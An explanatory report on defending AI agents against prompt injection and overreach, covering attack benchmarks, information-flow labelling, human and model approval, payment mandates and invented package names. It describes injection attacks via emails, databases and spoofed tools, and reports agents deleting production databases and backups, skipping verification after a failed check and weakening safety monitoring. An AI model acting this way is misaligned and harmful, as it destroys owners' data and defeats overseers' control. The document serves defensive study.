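The strongest recent test is in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, by Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026). It uses 100 scenarios in which a model uses tools for one task while an attacker tries to make it call an unrelated tool. In one, the user books a tutoring session while the attacker tries to make the model record a particular blood pressure and heart rate. The attacker's goals are mostly harmless so that a model can't pass just by recognising that an action is dangerous. An attack counts as successful only if the model calls the attacker's chosen tool with almost exactly the chosen values.

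The attacker was a group of 16 agents that shared notes and could see how the target responded. Together they had up to 320 tries per scenario. The results below are for Gemini 4 Argon as the attacking model.

| Target model | Attack succeeded within 150 tries | Within 320 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
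| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 99% | 99% |

These rates overstate the risk to a deployed product in some respects, because Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that Gemini has outside the model, and a real attacker rarely gets such detailed feedback. In a smaller test they ran with those defences on, an attacker using GLM-5.3 succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios from an older benchmark, with only 25 tries per scenario.

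How well a model resists attacks depends heavily on the attacker. When weaker models attacked Gemini 4 Argon, it resisted in at least 96% of scenarios over 150 tries. On attacks carried over from a public contest run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, recent Gemini models and some Claude models fail less than 1% of the time. A firm that relies on such a score assumes that attackers won't get better models. Dziemian (2026) describes the contest, in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models and none of the models was immune. Anthropic later reported that its Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark.

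A model's resistance to attack also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical screen without added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was still 57.1%. If attempts were independent, each with a 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would exceed 78.6% after only eight attempts, so some scenarios are probably much harder to attack than others. A buyer should ask for results from many attempts in its own setting.

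### Labelling sources

A somewhat stronger approach is to tell the model where each piece of text came from. The agent's software can mark the email as outside content, or transform it so that it looks different from instructions. In *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, Han (2026) labeled text by the channel it arrived through, such as a tool, memory or another agent. The labels markedly improved the models' recognition of malicious content in tests across three agent programs and five models.

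But a label in the prompt is only text, and it may not affect what the model does. Narisetty and colleagues report that adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues got past spotlighting, a marking technique, more than 95% of the time. A label protects more reliably when software outside the model reads it and can block an action because of it.

### Separating the planner from the reader

The Dual LLM pattern splits planning and reading between two models. The planner can call tools but receives only trusted text, mainly the user's request, while a quarantined model without tools reads untrusted data such as emails. CaMeL, a 2025 design, puts this pattern into practice. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that CaMeL's planner writes a short Python program that fixes the order of the tool calls, and that the quarantined model handles untrusted data without being able to change that order.

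For the accountant's request, the program might read the new invoices, extract an account number and amount from each, and pay. An instruction hidden in an invoice can't add a step that emails the customer list to a stranger, but it can still make the quarantined model return the wrong account number. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis, confirms that separation without labels does not prevent this. CaMeL therefore also records where each value came from and checks that record before a tool uses the value.

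The separation makes agents slower and reduces the number of tasks they complete. On AgentDojo, an older benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, CaMeL originally completed 77% of tasks under attack, against 84% for an undefended agent, with no successful injections of the kind it aims to stop. Its models read and wrote nearly three times as much text. *ToolFence* (2026), which compares several defences, found CaMeL significantly slower than filters and prompt-based methods.

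### One email under information-flow control

Information-flow control attaches a label to every value and works out the label of anything derived from it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built a system of this kind at Microsoft, called FIDES. Each value has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a list of people who may read it. If z is derived from x and y, then

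z is trusted only if x and y are both trusted
readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

The first line applies the low-water-mark rule from 1977 to individual values. FIDES then enforces fixed policies on tool calls. It allows an action with consequences only if the decision to take it and any arguments the policy specifies are trusted. Data may leave only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

Suppose the accountant asks the agent to read her latest email and, if it requests a meeting, add the meeting to her calendar. The email is from a supplier, who suggests meeting on Friday at 3 p.m. It also contains a hidden instruction to send the firm's price list to an outside address.

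1. The planner has seen only the accountant's request, so its context is trusted. It calls the mail tool.
2. The tool returns the email with an untrusted label. FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name, so the planner's context stays trusted.
3. The planner asks the quarantined model whether the variable contains a meeting request, and allows only "true" or "false" as an answer. The software that generates the reply rules out anything else.
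4. The planner looks at the answer. FIDES labels it as untrusted but limited to one of two values.
5. The planner asks the quarantined model to extract the date, time and participants, which go into a second variable that the planner doesn't see.
6. The planner calls the calendar tool with the second variable. The policy for this tool accepts a decision that depends on one true-or-false answer, and it allows untrusted event details, so the software creates the event.

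The hidden instruction has no effect, because the quarantined model has no tools and the planner never reads it. If the planner had opened the whole email, the planner's context would have become untrusted, and FIDES would have blocked it from sending the price list. The email can still put a false meeting in the calendar.

A payment needs a stricter policy, one that requires a trusted payee. If the agent extracts an account number from the email and passes it to the payment tool, the number keeps its untrusted label, so the policy blocks the call however convincing the email is.

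In the AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues counted 152 real successes for the attacker against a basic agent. Hiding untrusted text in variables reduced this to 21, and adding the policy checks reduced it to zero. However, they labeled as untrusted every field that an attack in the benchmark used, and a firm labeling its own data has no list of the fields attackers will use. They also left out the restriction to true-or-false answers, so the tests don't measure how safe steps 3 and 4 are in practice.

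Even correct labels don't track every kind of influence. Suppose an agent reads a confidential bank balance and sends a supplier a standard thank-you note only if the balance is above £1 million. The note contains nothing confidential, but its arrival reveals that the balance is above £1 million. Costa and colleagues say that FIDES does not prevent such leaks, because a rule strict enough to stop them would block too much. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* describes a similar case in which every tool call passes the label check but information still leaks.

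FIDES also assumes that the planner, the user and the tools are trustworthy. It can't help if someone has poisoned the planner's training data, or if a router changes the planner's replies.

### Endorsement

A business has to act on some outside information, so it needs a way to promote a value from untrusted to trusted, which is called endorsement. Something other than the model that produced the value must check it, because an attacker who controls the value may also control that model's assessment of it.

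The calendar example relies on checking the value's type. A true-or-false answer carries one bit of information and a choice from eight options carries three, which leaves little room for a hidden instruction. But even a one-bit answer can decide something important. A false "yes" to "Has the supplier confirmed the new account?" could send the money to a thief. Small answers also add up, since twenty true-or-false answers can distinguish about a million cases. A type check is therefore reasonable for choosing among harmless actions, but not for establishing a fact on which a payment depends.

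A person can also endorse data. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) added this option to FIDES in an agent called Prudentia. In their example, an email lists ten tasks. An agent that reads the email as untrusted text must ask for approval ten times, but if the user endorses the email, the agent asks only once and then does all ten tasks. The model may choose to ask for endorsement, but the label system determines when a person's consent is necessary, so an injection can't remove that requirement.

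This convenience is risky because endorsing an email promotes everything in it, including anything the user overlooked. Participants in Kao and colleagues' study overlooked every planted instruction. Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person would stop any action caused by an attack, so their experiments measure how much approval work the design saves, not whether people endorse the right things. They leave the approval screen's design to future work but suggest showing each value's origin and label.

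The best check on a bank account number is still the supplier record, provided the agent can't edit it. If the email gives a different number, a staff member who confirms the change by phone should approve only that number for that supplier. Checking the number's format is not enough, because a thief's account number would pass too.

### What strict labels cost

Early results support the objection that strict labels prevent useful work. The table shows the share of AgentDojo tasks that GPT-4o completed when there were no attacks.

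| Tasks | Basic agent, no policy checks | Basic agent, with policy checks | FIDES, with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Some failures are refusals the policy intends. Many banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which is what an attacker would want. Others are mistakes in handling variables, and a better model makes fewer of those. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

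Kolluri and colleagues argue that the comparison is unfair to labels because, in practice, a cautious firm makes an undefended agent ask before every consequential action. They therefore counted the tasks that an agent finished without asking anyone. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the basic agent finished 24.3% of tasks this way, the same agent with labels 35.5%, FIDES 50.1% and Prudentia 59.1%, so by this measure labels increase the amount of work an agent can do alone. When people could approve any number of actions, FIDES with o4-mini completed 75.7% of tasks with about 37 approvals in total, and Prudentia completed 73.2% with about 19.

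In a second benchmark, where agents used copies of GitLab and Reddit, attacks diverted the basic agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the site. None diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks. But the only tasks were posting a comment and upvoting a post, which the agent could do without reading anything an outsider had written.

Agents complete fewer tasks when the rules are poor. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each tool call against rules that a model writes, with a small open model on part of AgentDojo. Average attack success fell from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed to fool the rule-writing model succeeded only 2.6% of the time, though they caution that this may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. However, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task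 took about 15 times as many model calls.

These experiments used models that are now well behind the best, so the performance loss is probably smaller today on tasks where the main difficulty was handling variables. Better models won't help where untrusted text has to determine the action, as when the agent must read an email to find out which of ten jobs to do. Narisetty and colleagues call this the deepest open problem in the area. The wholesaler can largely avoid it by taking account numbers from its own records and checking amounts against its orders.

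### When stored output loses its source

Labels protect a firm only as long as they stay with the data. Suppose the agent summarises a supplier's email as "New account number from March" and saves the note in the supplier database. The database has no field for the note's origin, so the label is lost. A month later, a second agent prepares payments. Its developer has marked the database as trusted because it belongs to the firm, so the agent treats the note as the firm's own record, even though nobody endorsed the new account number.

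Even without an attacker, if the first model misreads a digit, the error becomes a record in the same way. If a second model makes the same mistake when reading the invoice, comparing its reading with the database will seem to confirm the wrong number.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes how an attack can cross from one agent to another. An attacker places an instruction in a database, and one agent retrieves it and passes it in a message to a second agent that handles email. The second agent's planner reads the instruction directly and sends private information to the attacker. Separating planner from reader inside each agent doesn't help if the second planner trusts the first agent's message.

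Models may also trust other agents more than they should. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, put instructions to install malware in a retrieval store, a collection of documents that an agent searches for relevant passages. Of 18 models current in July 2025, 15 followed the instructions. When another agent passed on the same instructions, all 18 did. These models are old, but a newer one would still have no evidence of where the other agent got its request unless the software supplied that evidence.

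An agent's memory has the same weakness. Siu and colleagues note that memory persists across tasks and sessions, so an entry planted today can corrupt decisions much later. Han cites research on entries that look harmless individually and take effect only in a particular situation, which makes them hard to find by reading the memory. Han also cites cases in which the agent's software, while rebuilding the prompt, relabelled text from a tool as an instruction from the user or developer.

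The remedy is to save provenance metadata with each value: the original message, the time, the model that processed it, the other inputs and the resulting label. A summary should take the label of its least trusted source, and every database and agent that handles it must pass the label on. Systems should treat unlabeled data as untrusted. Narisetty and colleagues report that the deployed form of FIDES treats it as trusted by default, so a single connection that omits the label can defeat the protection.

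Metadata that an attacker can't alter can show which email a number came from, which program extracted it and whether anyone has changed it since. Mail authentication can also confirm the domain that sent the email. The number can still be wrong, because a thief may be using the supplier's real mailbox or the model may have copied the number incorrectly. The metadata can also be wrong from the start, for example if the accountant pastes a stranger's text into her own request and the software labels it as hers.

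Metadata also cannot show which of a model's inputs influenced its answer. FIDES therefore gives each answer the combined label of everything the model read. This rule is safe, but one untrusted email makes a whole summary untrusted, so long summaries become nearly useless for consequential actions. Storing each fact separately, with its own label and a link to the original, is better. When a payment later depends on an account number, the firm can go back to the email and check that number with the supplier, without distrusting everything else in the agent's memory.

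## Letting a model change configurations or make payments

An agent with narrow permissions and well-labelled data can still do damage. An agent allowed to edit the firewall can open the wrong port, and one allowed to pay suppliers can pay the same invoice twice. The usual precaution is to let the model only propose actions, which must pass several checks before other software carries them out.

### From proposal to rollback

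Suppose the wholesaler opens a second warehouse, and an engineer asks an agent to let the scanners there reach the delivery database. The firm describes its servers and network rules in text files for Terraform, a tool that compares the files with the running systems and changes the systems to match. The agent can edit the files but has no credential for the firewall.

| Step | Choices | How failure shows |
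|---|---|---|
| Propose | The model writes the whole change, fills in a form or picks a prepared change | The proposal contains a value that nobody supplied |
| Validate | Check the form, the exact values or a full set of security rules | A well-formed change has the wrong target |
| Simulate | List the effects, run a copy of the system or model it mathematically | The list includes an effect nobody asked for, or the live system behaves differently |
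| Approve | A person, a second model or both | The approver accepts nearly everything within seconds |
| Execute | The agent's own account or a separate program | The executed change differs from the approved one |
| Roll back | Reverse the change, restore a backup or hold the change before release | The backup is missing, old or deleted along with the original |

As with payments, validation has to cover the exact values, because a firewall rule that admits every address on the internet is still valid Terraform. The firm's own rules could require an address range that belongs to the warehouse and a port from an approved list. The agent must also be unable to turn the check off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example, adapted from the company's incident log, in which a deployment failed a check and the company's coding agent tried again with an option that skips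 verification.

Terraform's "plan" command lists what a change would create, alter or destroy. If a one-line firewall change would also replace the database, the engineer can see that before it happens. For a payment, software can post the entry to a copy of the ledger and check whether the invoice has already been paid. A simulation may be wrong if it doesn't match the live system, for example because somebody has since edited the firewall by hand.

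In Zorz's (2026) interview *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, recommends separate permissions for proposing a change and applying it. The agent may run the plan, but its change then goes through the same review and release process as an engineer's. The release software should also confirm that it is running what the approver saw. It can store a hash of the approved plan and refuse any plan with a different hash.

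A firewall rule is easy to reverse as long as the engineer can still reach the firewall. Some routers guard against lockouts by restoring the old configuration unless someone confirms the new one within a few minutes. Staff can restore deleted data only from a backup. With hourly backups, a deletion at a random moment loses half an hour of records on average, if the agent's credentials can't delete the backups too. Payments are the hardest to reverse because a thief can move the money on at once. Holding each payment to a new account for a day gives staff time to cancel it.

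### How often model-written configurations are wrong

Published error rates are high, though most come from models well behind today's best. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz, 2026) tested seven models on writing Terraform for 17 tasks on Amazon's cloud, with 510 attempts per model. The commercial models' results follow.

| Model | Valid Terraform | Valid and passed "plan" |
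|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 85.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 80.4% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.6% | 59.4% |

Most of these failures are harmless. Across all seven models, 346 of the 413 failures at the plan stage came from a required variable with no value, which stops Terraform before it changes anything. Security faults are more dangerous because Terraform will still apply an insecure file. Even when the prompt listed the security rules in detail, only 23.1% of Claude Opus 4's valid files passed every rule in Checkov, a security scanner, while 92.5% passed Trivy, another scanner. The two scanners check for different faults, and a file fails Checkov if it breaks a single rule, so the lower figure doesn't mean that three quarters of the files were dangerous. WizardCoder-33B, a small open model, wrote valid Terraform 77.8% of the time, but none of it passed Checkov.

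Benchmarks can be faulty. *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2026) cites a 2024 result in which GPT-4 scored 86.6% on Python tests but 19.36% on IaC-Eval, a set of Terraform tasks. When *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025) ran IaC-Eval's own reference answers, only 59% completed the plan stage.

Networks are harder because a device can accept every command while the network as a whole does the wrong thing. *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 231 broken networks of 20 to 754 devices, simulating where traffic would go after each proposed repair. The best model fully repaired 25% of the networks. Models restored up to 60% of the lost behaviour on average, but they often broke something that had worked. The test was severe because networks had up to eight faults at once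 and the models could not try a repair and see the result.

*NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) did give agents that chance. Over 3,840 runs on emulated networks, agents with the best models solved many tasks, though not reliably in every setting. Weaker agents often departed from the specification or gave up after unexpected feedback. The firm should test that the network behaves as intended, for example that the scanners can reach the database and nobody else can, and not just that the devices accepted the commands.

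Few studies measure people on the same work as AI agents. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) compared 2,645 matched pairs of Terraform changes, one by an agent and one by a person, and found no detectable difference in how often they introduced patterns that waste computing resources. This result is mildly reassuring about cost, but it doesn't cover outages or security holes.

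### Agents that deleted production systems

In April 2026, an agent in Cursor, a coding tool, was doing a routine task for a startup called PocketOS. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, reports that the agent found a credential in the code it was scanning, used it to reach the production database (the live one the business depended on), and deleted the database and its backups. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, also puts the time at nine seconds, too short for anyone to intervene. Whoever found the credential could use it, and no separate permission protected the backups.

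In July, Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), blames the unrestricted rights the developer had granted and reports that backups recovered only part of the data. If the agent had held a credential for the test database alone, the same mistake would have produced an error message.

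The third case is less certain. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) describes an agent that reportedly deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality competition show. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, the agent had access to the production server. An agent that could only read finished files and write new ones could not have deleted the final cut.

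Companies that build these agents have had similar problems. Anthropic's incident log records one agent deleting shared code branches after misreading an instruction, and another trying to change the structure of a production database. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. An agent's permissions should therefore exclude logging and monitoring settings, as well as the backups.

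### Approval by a person

Many products ask the user to approve each risky action, but people soon stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most requests are harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. To test for it, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

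Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result because it sells the automated alternative. The testers also had little to lose, since they weren't working on their own systems, so an owner might do better than 13.6%. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, because the testers had just as little to lose at the start.

Prompts also often omit what the person needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt gave a command but not its effect on the files. Some reports fall into both groups. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

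A fuller screen helps people judge an agent's requests. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent told to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead it to copy raw invoice rows into a file and ask to send it. The recipient and file name look fine, so the request seems harmless to anyone who doesn't know what is in the file. In the study, 80 volunteers each used one of four versions of the screen to judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

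| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The difference between the last two screens may be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Every other request the volunteers saw was also unsafe, which would keep anyone alert, so a clerk who sees one unsafe request a year would probably do worse.

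The number of approval requests is a further problem. In an illustrative sample from inside OpenAI, 720 of 10,000 agent actions would have needed approval (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). Reading them at 33 seconds each would take 6.6 hours.

Standing rules, such as "never delete anything", might reduce the burden. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested them with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each person supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. People who had to review every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach. Those who wrote standing rules blocked about 40%, because they mostly chose "ask me" and then approved the action when asked. In a third group, a model selected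 the actions that needed a decision. It flagged all seven oversteps, but people still approved 46% of them. Some participants may have welcomed the extra help, since at least 84% in every group approved an unrequested call to confirm a flight.

People may pay more attention when they are asked to approve fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but they appear to read them.

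### Approval by a second model

A model can review every action in a session without tiring. In Anthropic's design, the reviewing model receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it, or the web pages and files the agent has read, which might contain an injection.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* independently tested this reviewer on tasks where the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope was not. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports the error rates.

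| Test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked | What the test can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, planted commands | People 86.4%, model 11% | Not reported | Attention to one obvious danger among routine requests |
| Anthropic, staff's real work | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 | Errors on one company's ordinary tasks |
| BestHub, ambiguous tasks | 81.0% | 19.8% | Errors when the user's wording leaves the scope open |
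| Trębacz and colleagues, invented cases | 9.7% | Not reported | Detection of kinds of overreach the testers had thought of |

The miss rates differ so much mainly because the tests contain different actions. The 17% figure also comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised the action. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the shared history.

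*Measuring the Permission Gate* attributes much of the 81.0% figure to file edits that the system didn't monitor. Anthropic's design lets an agent edit files inside its project without review, and if those files configure a live system, an edit can be as harmful as a command. OpenAI's reviewer likewise examines only actions that cross the boundary of a restricted workspace. It approved 99.1% of those requests in internal use, but nobody knows how many of the refused requests were harmless, so this doesn't give a false-alarm rate. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and they don't expect such systems to give firm guarantees.

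In Anthropic's experiment, requiring approval from both the model and a person would have added little protection. The model missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those, so requiring both approvals would have cut the misses to 110. A careful engineer with a good display and few requests to review should catch more than a tired tester. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes production changes themselves. A sensible division is to have fixed rules block what is never acceptable, a model screen the rest, and a person review the simulated effects of the few changes that would be hard to undo.

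### How a payment mandate works

For payments, the person's approval can be a signed record that later links can check. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) calls this record a mandate. The first version, from 2025, mainly covered purchases where the user approves the final basket. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added purchases made while the user is away. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. If the wholesaler's accountant asks an agent to buy a label printer and stays to approve the purchase, the steps are as follows.

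1. The agent chooses a printer and assembles a basket with the merchant. The merchant signs the final checkout, which fixes the items and the price.
2. The agent asks a credential provider, the service that holds the accountant's payment details, for her options and selects one.
3. The agent drafts two mandates. The Checkout Mandate tells the merchant that she authorised this purchase, and the Payment Mandate tells the payment companies that she authorised this amount. Both contain the same hash of the merchant's signed checkout.
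4. A trusted screen, which no language model controls, displays the contents. If she agrees, the system signs the mandates with her credential or with a key held by a trusted agent provider.
5. The credential provider verifies the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token.
6. The merchant compares the Checkout Mandate with the checkout it signed, then takes payment through its processor. Both sides issue receipts.

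The shared hash ties the approval to one purchase. If the agent tries to use the Payment Mandate for a different basket, the hashes won't match and the payment fails. The Payment Mandate contains the amount, and the merchant's signed checkout identifies the seller and the goods, which establishes what the payment is for.

If the accountant wants to leave before the purchase, she first signs "open" mandates that set conditions, such as a maximum price and a list of permitted sellers, and include the agent's public key. When the agent finds a printer, it uses its own key to sign "closed" mandates for that purchase. The merchant and the credential provider must check that the closed mandates fall within the open ones, much as a service checks a narrowed token. The accountant never sees the final basket, so her protection depends on how well the conditions match what she wanted.

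Other schemes divided the work differently at their 2025 launches. OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol gave the merchant a payment token limited by seller, amount and expiry time. Mastercard's Agent Pay replaced the card number with a token for a registered agent, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol had agents sign their web requests so that merchants could recognise the agents. Aviv and colleagues cite a comparison by Hu and Rong, who found that no agentic payment protocol fully secures both the user's authorisation and accountability for the settlement.

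### Valid signatures on the wrong purchase

A mandate protects a purchase only after somebody signs it. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), which attacked the first version of AP2 with prompt injection, points out that the protocol doesn't guarantee the information used to build a mandate is trustworthy. Other researchers found ways to reuse old mandates, and version 0.2 added defences against that.

Aviv and colleagues catalogued 48 threats to version 0.2 and rated eight as high risk. They found no complete public deployment, so they attacked a system they built themselves. In one attack, a user asks for a camera costing no more than $50. The merchant claims in its catalogue that the purchase may need up to $80 of "headroom", and its quotation tool returns a range of $50 to $80 with no payee. The agent copies both into the open mandate. A second agent is supposed to object, but a recent change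 to its prompt makes it accept deviations that the context seems to justify. The user sees the $80 ceiling, presented as a technicality, and signs. The merchant then charges $80, and every signature is valid.

The attack works only if several things go wrong together, including the changed prompt and the user's consent. Two fixed checks would stop it. The trusted screen could reject any maximum above the user's stated limit and refuse a mandate without a payee unless the user had explicitly agreed to leave the payee out.

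In another attack, a merchant registers a tool under almost the same name as the official price tool on a shared server. Some requests reach the merchant's version, which returns correct prices but collects transaction numbers. The merchant then uses a real transaction number to call tools reserved for the credential provider, which answers because the request arrives on a legitimate channel. This is another confused deputy attack, and the credential provider can prevent it by authenticating each caller and its role. These demonstrations show that the attacks are possible, but not how often they would succeed against a commercial service.

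### Limits on the total

Many firms let an agent make small payments without asking. With a limit of €50 per payment, an agent that makes 200 payments of €49 moves

200 × €49 = €9,800

without breaking the rule. A duplicated instruction or a program stuck in a loop could do this as easily as a thief. Asking a person each time may not help much. In Yan's study, between 35% and 61% of the people asked, depending on the group, approved $12 of travel insurance that nobody had requested.

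The missing rule is a cumulative limit. Let L be the limit per payment, C the limit on the total over a period, and S the sum already paid or reserved in that period. The software allows a payment of x only if

x ≤ L and S + x ≤ C.

With L at €50 and C at €500 a day, the first ten payments go through and total €490. The eleventh would bring the total to €539, so the software blocks it.

A careless implementation can still allow the whole loss. If 200 requests arrive together and the software checks them all before recording any, S is zero at every check, so all the requests pass and €9,800 leaves the account. The software therefore has to reserve the amount in the same step as the check. The total must also cover the whole firm, because 20 agents with separate €500 limits can spend €490 each, again €9,800 in total. A limit that resets at midnight allows €490 just before midnight and another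 €490 just after, which a rolling 24-hour total prevents.

AP2's open mandates can include a budget, and Aviv and colleagues list enforcement of cumulative limits among the protocol's security requirements. They also identify an attack in which several agents use one open mandate at once. A merchant that knows only about its own sales can't detect this attack. The credential provider can track total spending better because it checks every Payment Mandate, but a user with two providers would also need a limit at the bank.

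### Who bears the loss

AP2 supplies evidence for a dispute but doesn't change how card networks and banks process payments. Existing law and contracts still determine who pays, and they were mostly written for people who make payments themselves. In the United States, for example, the Truth in Lending Act limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. That limit doesn't apply to a payment the cardholder authorised, and a bank could present a signed mandate as proof of authorisation.

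The outcome probably depends on which link failed. If a credential provider accepts a forged mandate or ignores a spending limit, the user has a good argument that she never authorised the payment. If the merchant sends the wrong goods, she has an ordinary complaint against it. Her position is weakest in a case like the $80 camera, where she signed the terms and every check passed. She would have to show that the merchant misled her or that the agent's provider was negligent, and the provider's contract may exclude such claims.

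Evidence for a dispute may also be incomplete. Aviv and colleagues note that a marketplace's signature can hide the seller who set the terms, and that data-deletion rules can destroy needed records. A firm that lets an agent buy things should keep the mandates, the receipts, its original instructions, the offers the agent received and exactly what the approval screen displayed. Bank transfers are usually harder to reverse than card payments, so the firm should assume it will bear any loss from them and set the cumulative limit at an amount it can afford to lose.

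## Accepting software and model files into the supply chain

The wholesaler also relies on software that strangers wrote. Suppose one of its developers asks a coding agent to add a feature that reads barcodes from photographs of delivery notes. The agent chooses a package for this and writes the code that calls it. A second agent reviews the change, an automated build turns the program into an installable file, and a release job puts it into service. The package's maintainers may use agents in the same way, so models may have made similar decisions about the package without the wholesaler knowing.

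| Step | What a model may decide | What can go wrong | A fixed check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a dependency | The package's name, version and source | The package belongs to an attacker | A list of approved packages and registries |
| Write the code | How to make the tests pass | The agent fakes a missing part | Tests the agent can't edit, run on a clean machine |
| Review the change | Whether to accept it | Text in the change steers the reviewer | A reviewing agent without credentials |
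| Run the build | Which commands to run | An outsider's code runs next to release credentials | Isolation between builds, including their caches |
| Publish the release | What to release and when | The release comes from the wrong repository | A maintainer's approval with a second factor |

### Invented package names

Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. Normally the install command fails and the developer notices. But anyone can register an unused name on a public registry, so an attacker can collect these made-up names, register one and publish malware under it. The same command then succeeds and installs the malware. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

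The best-known measurement of how often models invent package names is now out of date. In a 2025 paper, Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code. Commercial models invented about 5% of the packages they named, and open-weight models, which anyone can download, invented about 22%. Xygeni's *Slopsquatting Evolution* (2026) reports that when researchers ran the same prompts ten times, 43% of the invented names appeared every time. An attacker can therefore predict promising names to register by asking models ordinary programming questions.

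Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, tested five leading 2026 models on 199,840 pieces of Python and JavaScript code and checked the package names against the live registries. The models invented 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they mentioned. This is about the same rate as commercial models in 2024, although open-weight models no longer do worse. All five models produced 104 of the invented names, so an attacker who registers one of these can reach users of all five, and a second model asked to confirm the name may also accept it. At least 23 of the invented names had once hosted malware that the registries later removed, and someone registered another with malware after the test.

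Agents that can look up package names should invent fewer dependencies than models that write code in one go. TrendAI, a security vendor, reports that live lookups reduce invented dependencies in coding agents but don't eliminate them. A lookup also doesn't help once somebody has registered the invented name. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), half of the names that small local models invented already existed on PyPI, the main Python registry, as low-quality packages or lookalikes. *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes monitoring the model as it writes so that it can't produce an invented name, but a real name can still belong to a malicious package. A list of packages approved by the firm's own staff protects against both invented names and malicious packages.

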